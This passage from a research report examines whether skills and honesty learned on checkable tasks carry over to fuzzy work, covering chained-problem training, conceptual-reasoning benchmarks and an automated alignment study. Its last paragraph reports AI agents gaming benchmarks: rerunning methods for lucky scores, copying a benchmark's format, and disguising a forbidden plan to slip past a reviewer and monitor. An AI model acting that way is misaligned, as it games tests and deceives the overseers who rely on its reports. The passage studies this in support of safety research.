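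The order of training mattered too. A model trained only on chains of five did not improve on them, because it almost never earned a reward. At a success rate of 3.6%, eight attempts have about a 25% chance of including a correct one. After training on chains of up to four, the success rate on chains of five was 9.2%, which raises that chance to about 54%. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, training directly on full-length chains requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with length. If the chains are lengthened gradually, the number grows only polynomially, which is about as good as rewarding every step. A developer may therefore be able to avoid judging individual steps if shorter versions of the task exist.

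The skill also carried over to problems the researchers hadn't built. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single problems. On logic puzzles it rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Accuracy on geometry fell slightly. Software can check the answers to all of these tasks, so the experiment shows that skill carries over from easy checkable tasks to harder ones, but it doesn't test tasks that nobody can check.

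Motwani and colleagues call their chained problems "relatively artificial". The prompt lists every problem in order, so the model never has to decide what to do next, and only a number passes from one problem to another. In a real project, an early result can change which questions are worth asking. A mistake in a chain also usually makes the final number wrong, so the model gets no reward, whereas the mistake in the survey analysis produced a plausible result.

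### Tasks without an answer key

Researchers have also begun to measure progress on fuzzy tasks directly. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark, now known as LMCA, that covers philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. It has models rate objections and compares their ratings with those of experts. It uses objections because experts can often agree on whether a particular objection to utilitarianism, for instance, is any good, even though they can't settle whether utilitarianism is true.

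One text contains an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise only reports what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave at least 0.95 to a different objection, that the second premise is the moral one because it implies people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

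The benchmark in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) now has 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings, which implies that more than half of the arguments have only one rater. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. When experts strongly disagree about an argument, they discuss it and may revise their ratings. Four to six people independently rated a further check set of about 50 arguments, then discussed them for seven to eight hours.

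According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts don't agree perfectly, the benchmark's creators estimate that even ideal ratings would score only about 85. The score measures agreement with a small group of researchers, so a model that shared their blind spots would get credit for it. A model may also score well by recognising style, because Cooper and colleagues note that model-written objections are disproportionately weak, while the long objections Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves are almost always strong.

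Scores have nevertheless risen steadily. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to approach the ceiling in about a year. Todd extrapolates from the trend that models will match experts in the first half of 2028, though he says conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than other skills. He also points to progress on realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 could complete none of them in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 could complete about 16% by November.

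These trends show that models are getting better at fuzzy work, but not that training on checkable tasks is the reason. Developers also use more pretraining and more human feedback, and may train on fuzzy tasks directly. Cooper and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause by comparing 2025 models with and without extended reasoning, a skill that developers train largely on mathematics and code. Extended reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, usually by a small amount. Their best guess is that this training didn't carry over to conceptual questions. But turning off reasoning doesn't undo everything a model learned while training to reason, so the comparison could miss some carry-over. The result may also differ for newer models.

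Judging research plans is closer to the work that safety researchers would like to delegate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals, so even this experiment uses expert opinion as a proxy for research quality.

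### Whether honesty carries over

None of these results shows that a model trained on checkable tasks will be honest about other work. The most direct evidence on honesty comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in Anthropic's Fellows programme. In it, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and exploiting a flawed measure of success.

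Chen and colleagues chose behaviours with public benchmarks for three reasons. The benchmarks make success measurable, which it isn't in research on scalable oversight itself. Testing each idea is slow, so progress on these problems is limited by how much time human researchers have. And each fix is tested against a benchmark, so the agents can't succeed merely by persuading a reviewer. On this last point, Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning about flawed human judgement.

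For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method had to work on all of them. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. All ten methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For deception, a model trained to stay truthful under one set of pressures was also more truthful under another. Training against only one benchmark did not carry over in this way.

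The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that people worked on. On deception, agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for six people's methods. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents picked the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

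In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This supports the idea that one model can help align the next, at least when an outside test can detect the fault. But Sonnet 5 used the same audit to guide its search, so the 65% may overstate how well the method works.

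The fixes may also have reduced some of the models' abilities. The small models' instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the study's check because it could rule out only larger losses. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would need to if a developer did honesty training before training on long projects.

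Every test in the study covers a kind of misbehaviour that someone already knows how to recognise. The agents that did the research also showed that skilled agents can be dishonest. A monitor found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but some agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognise it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.
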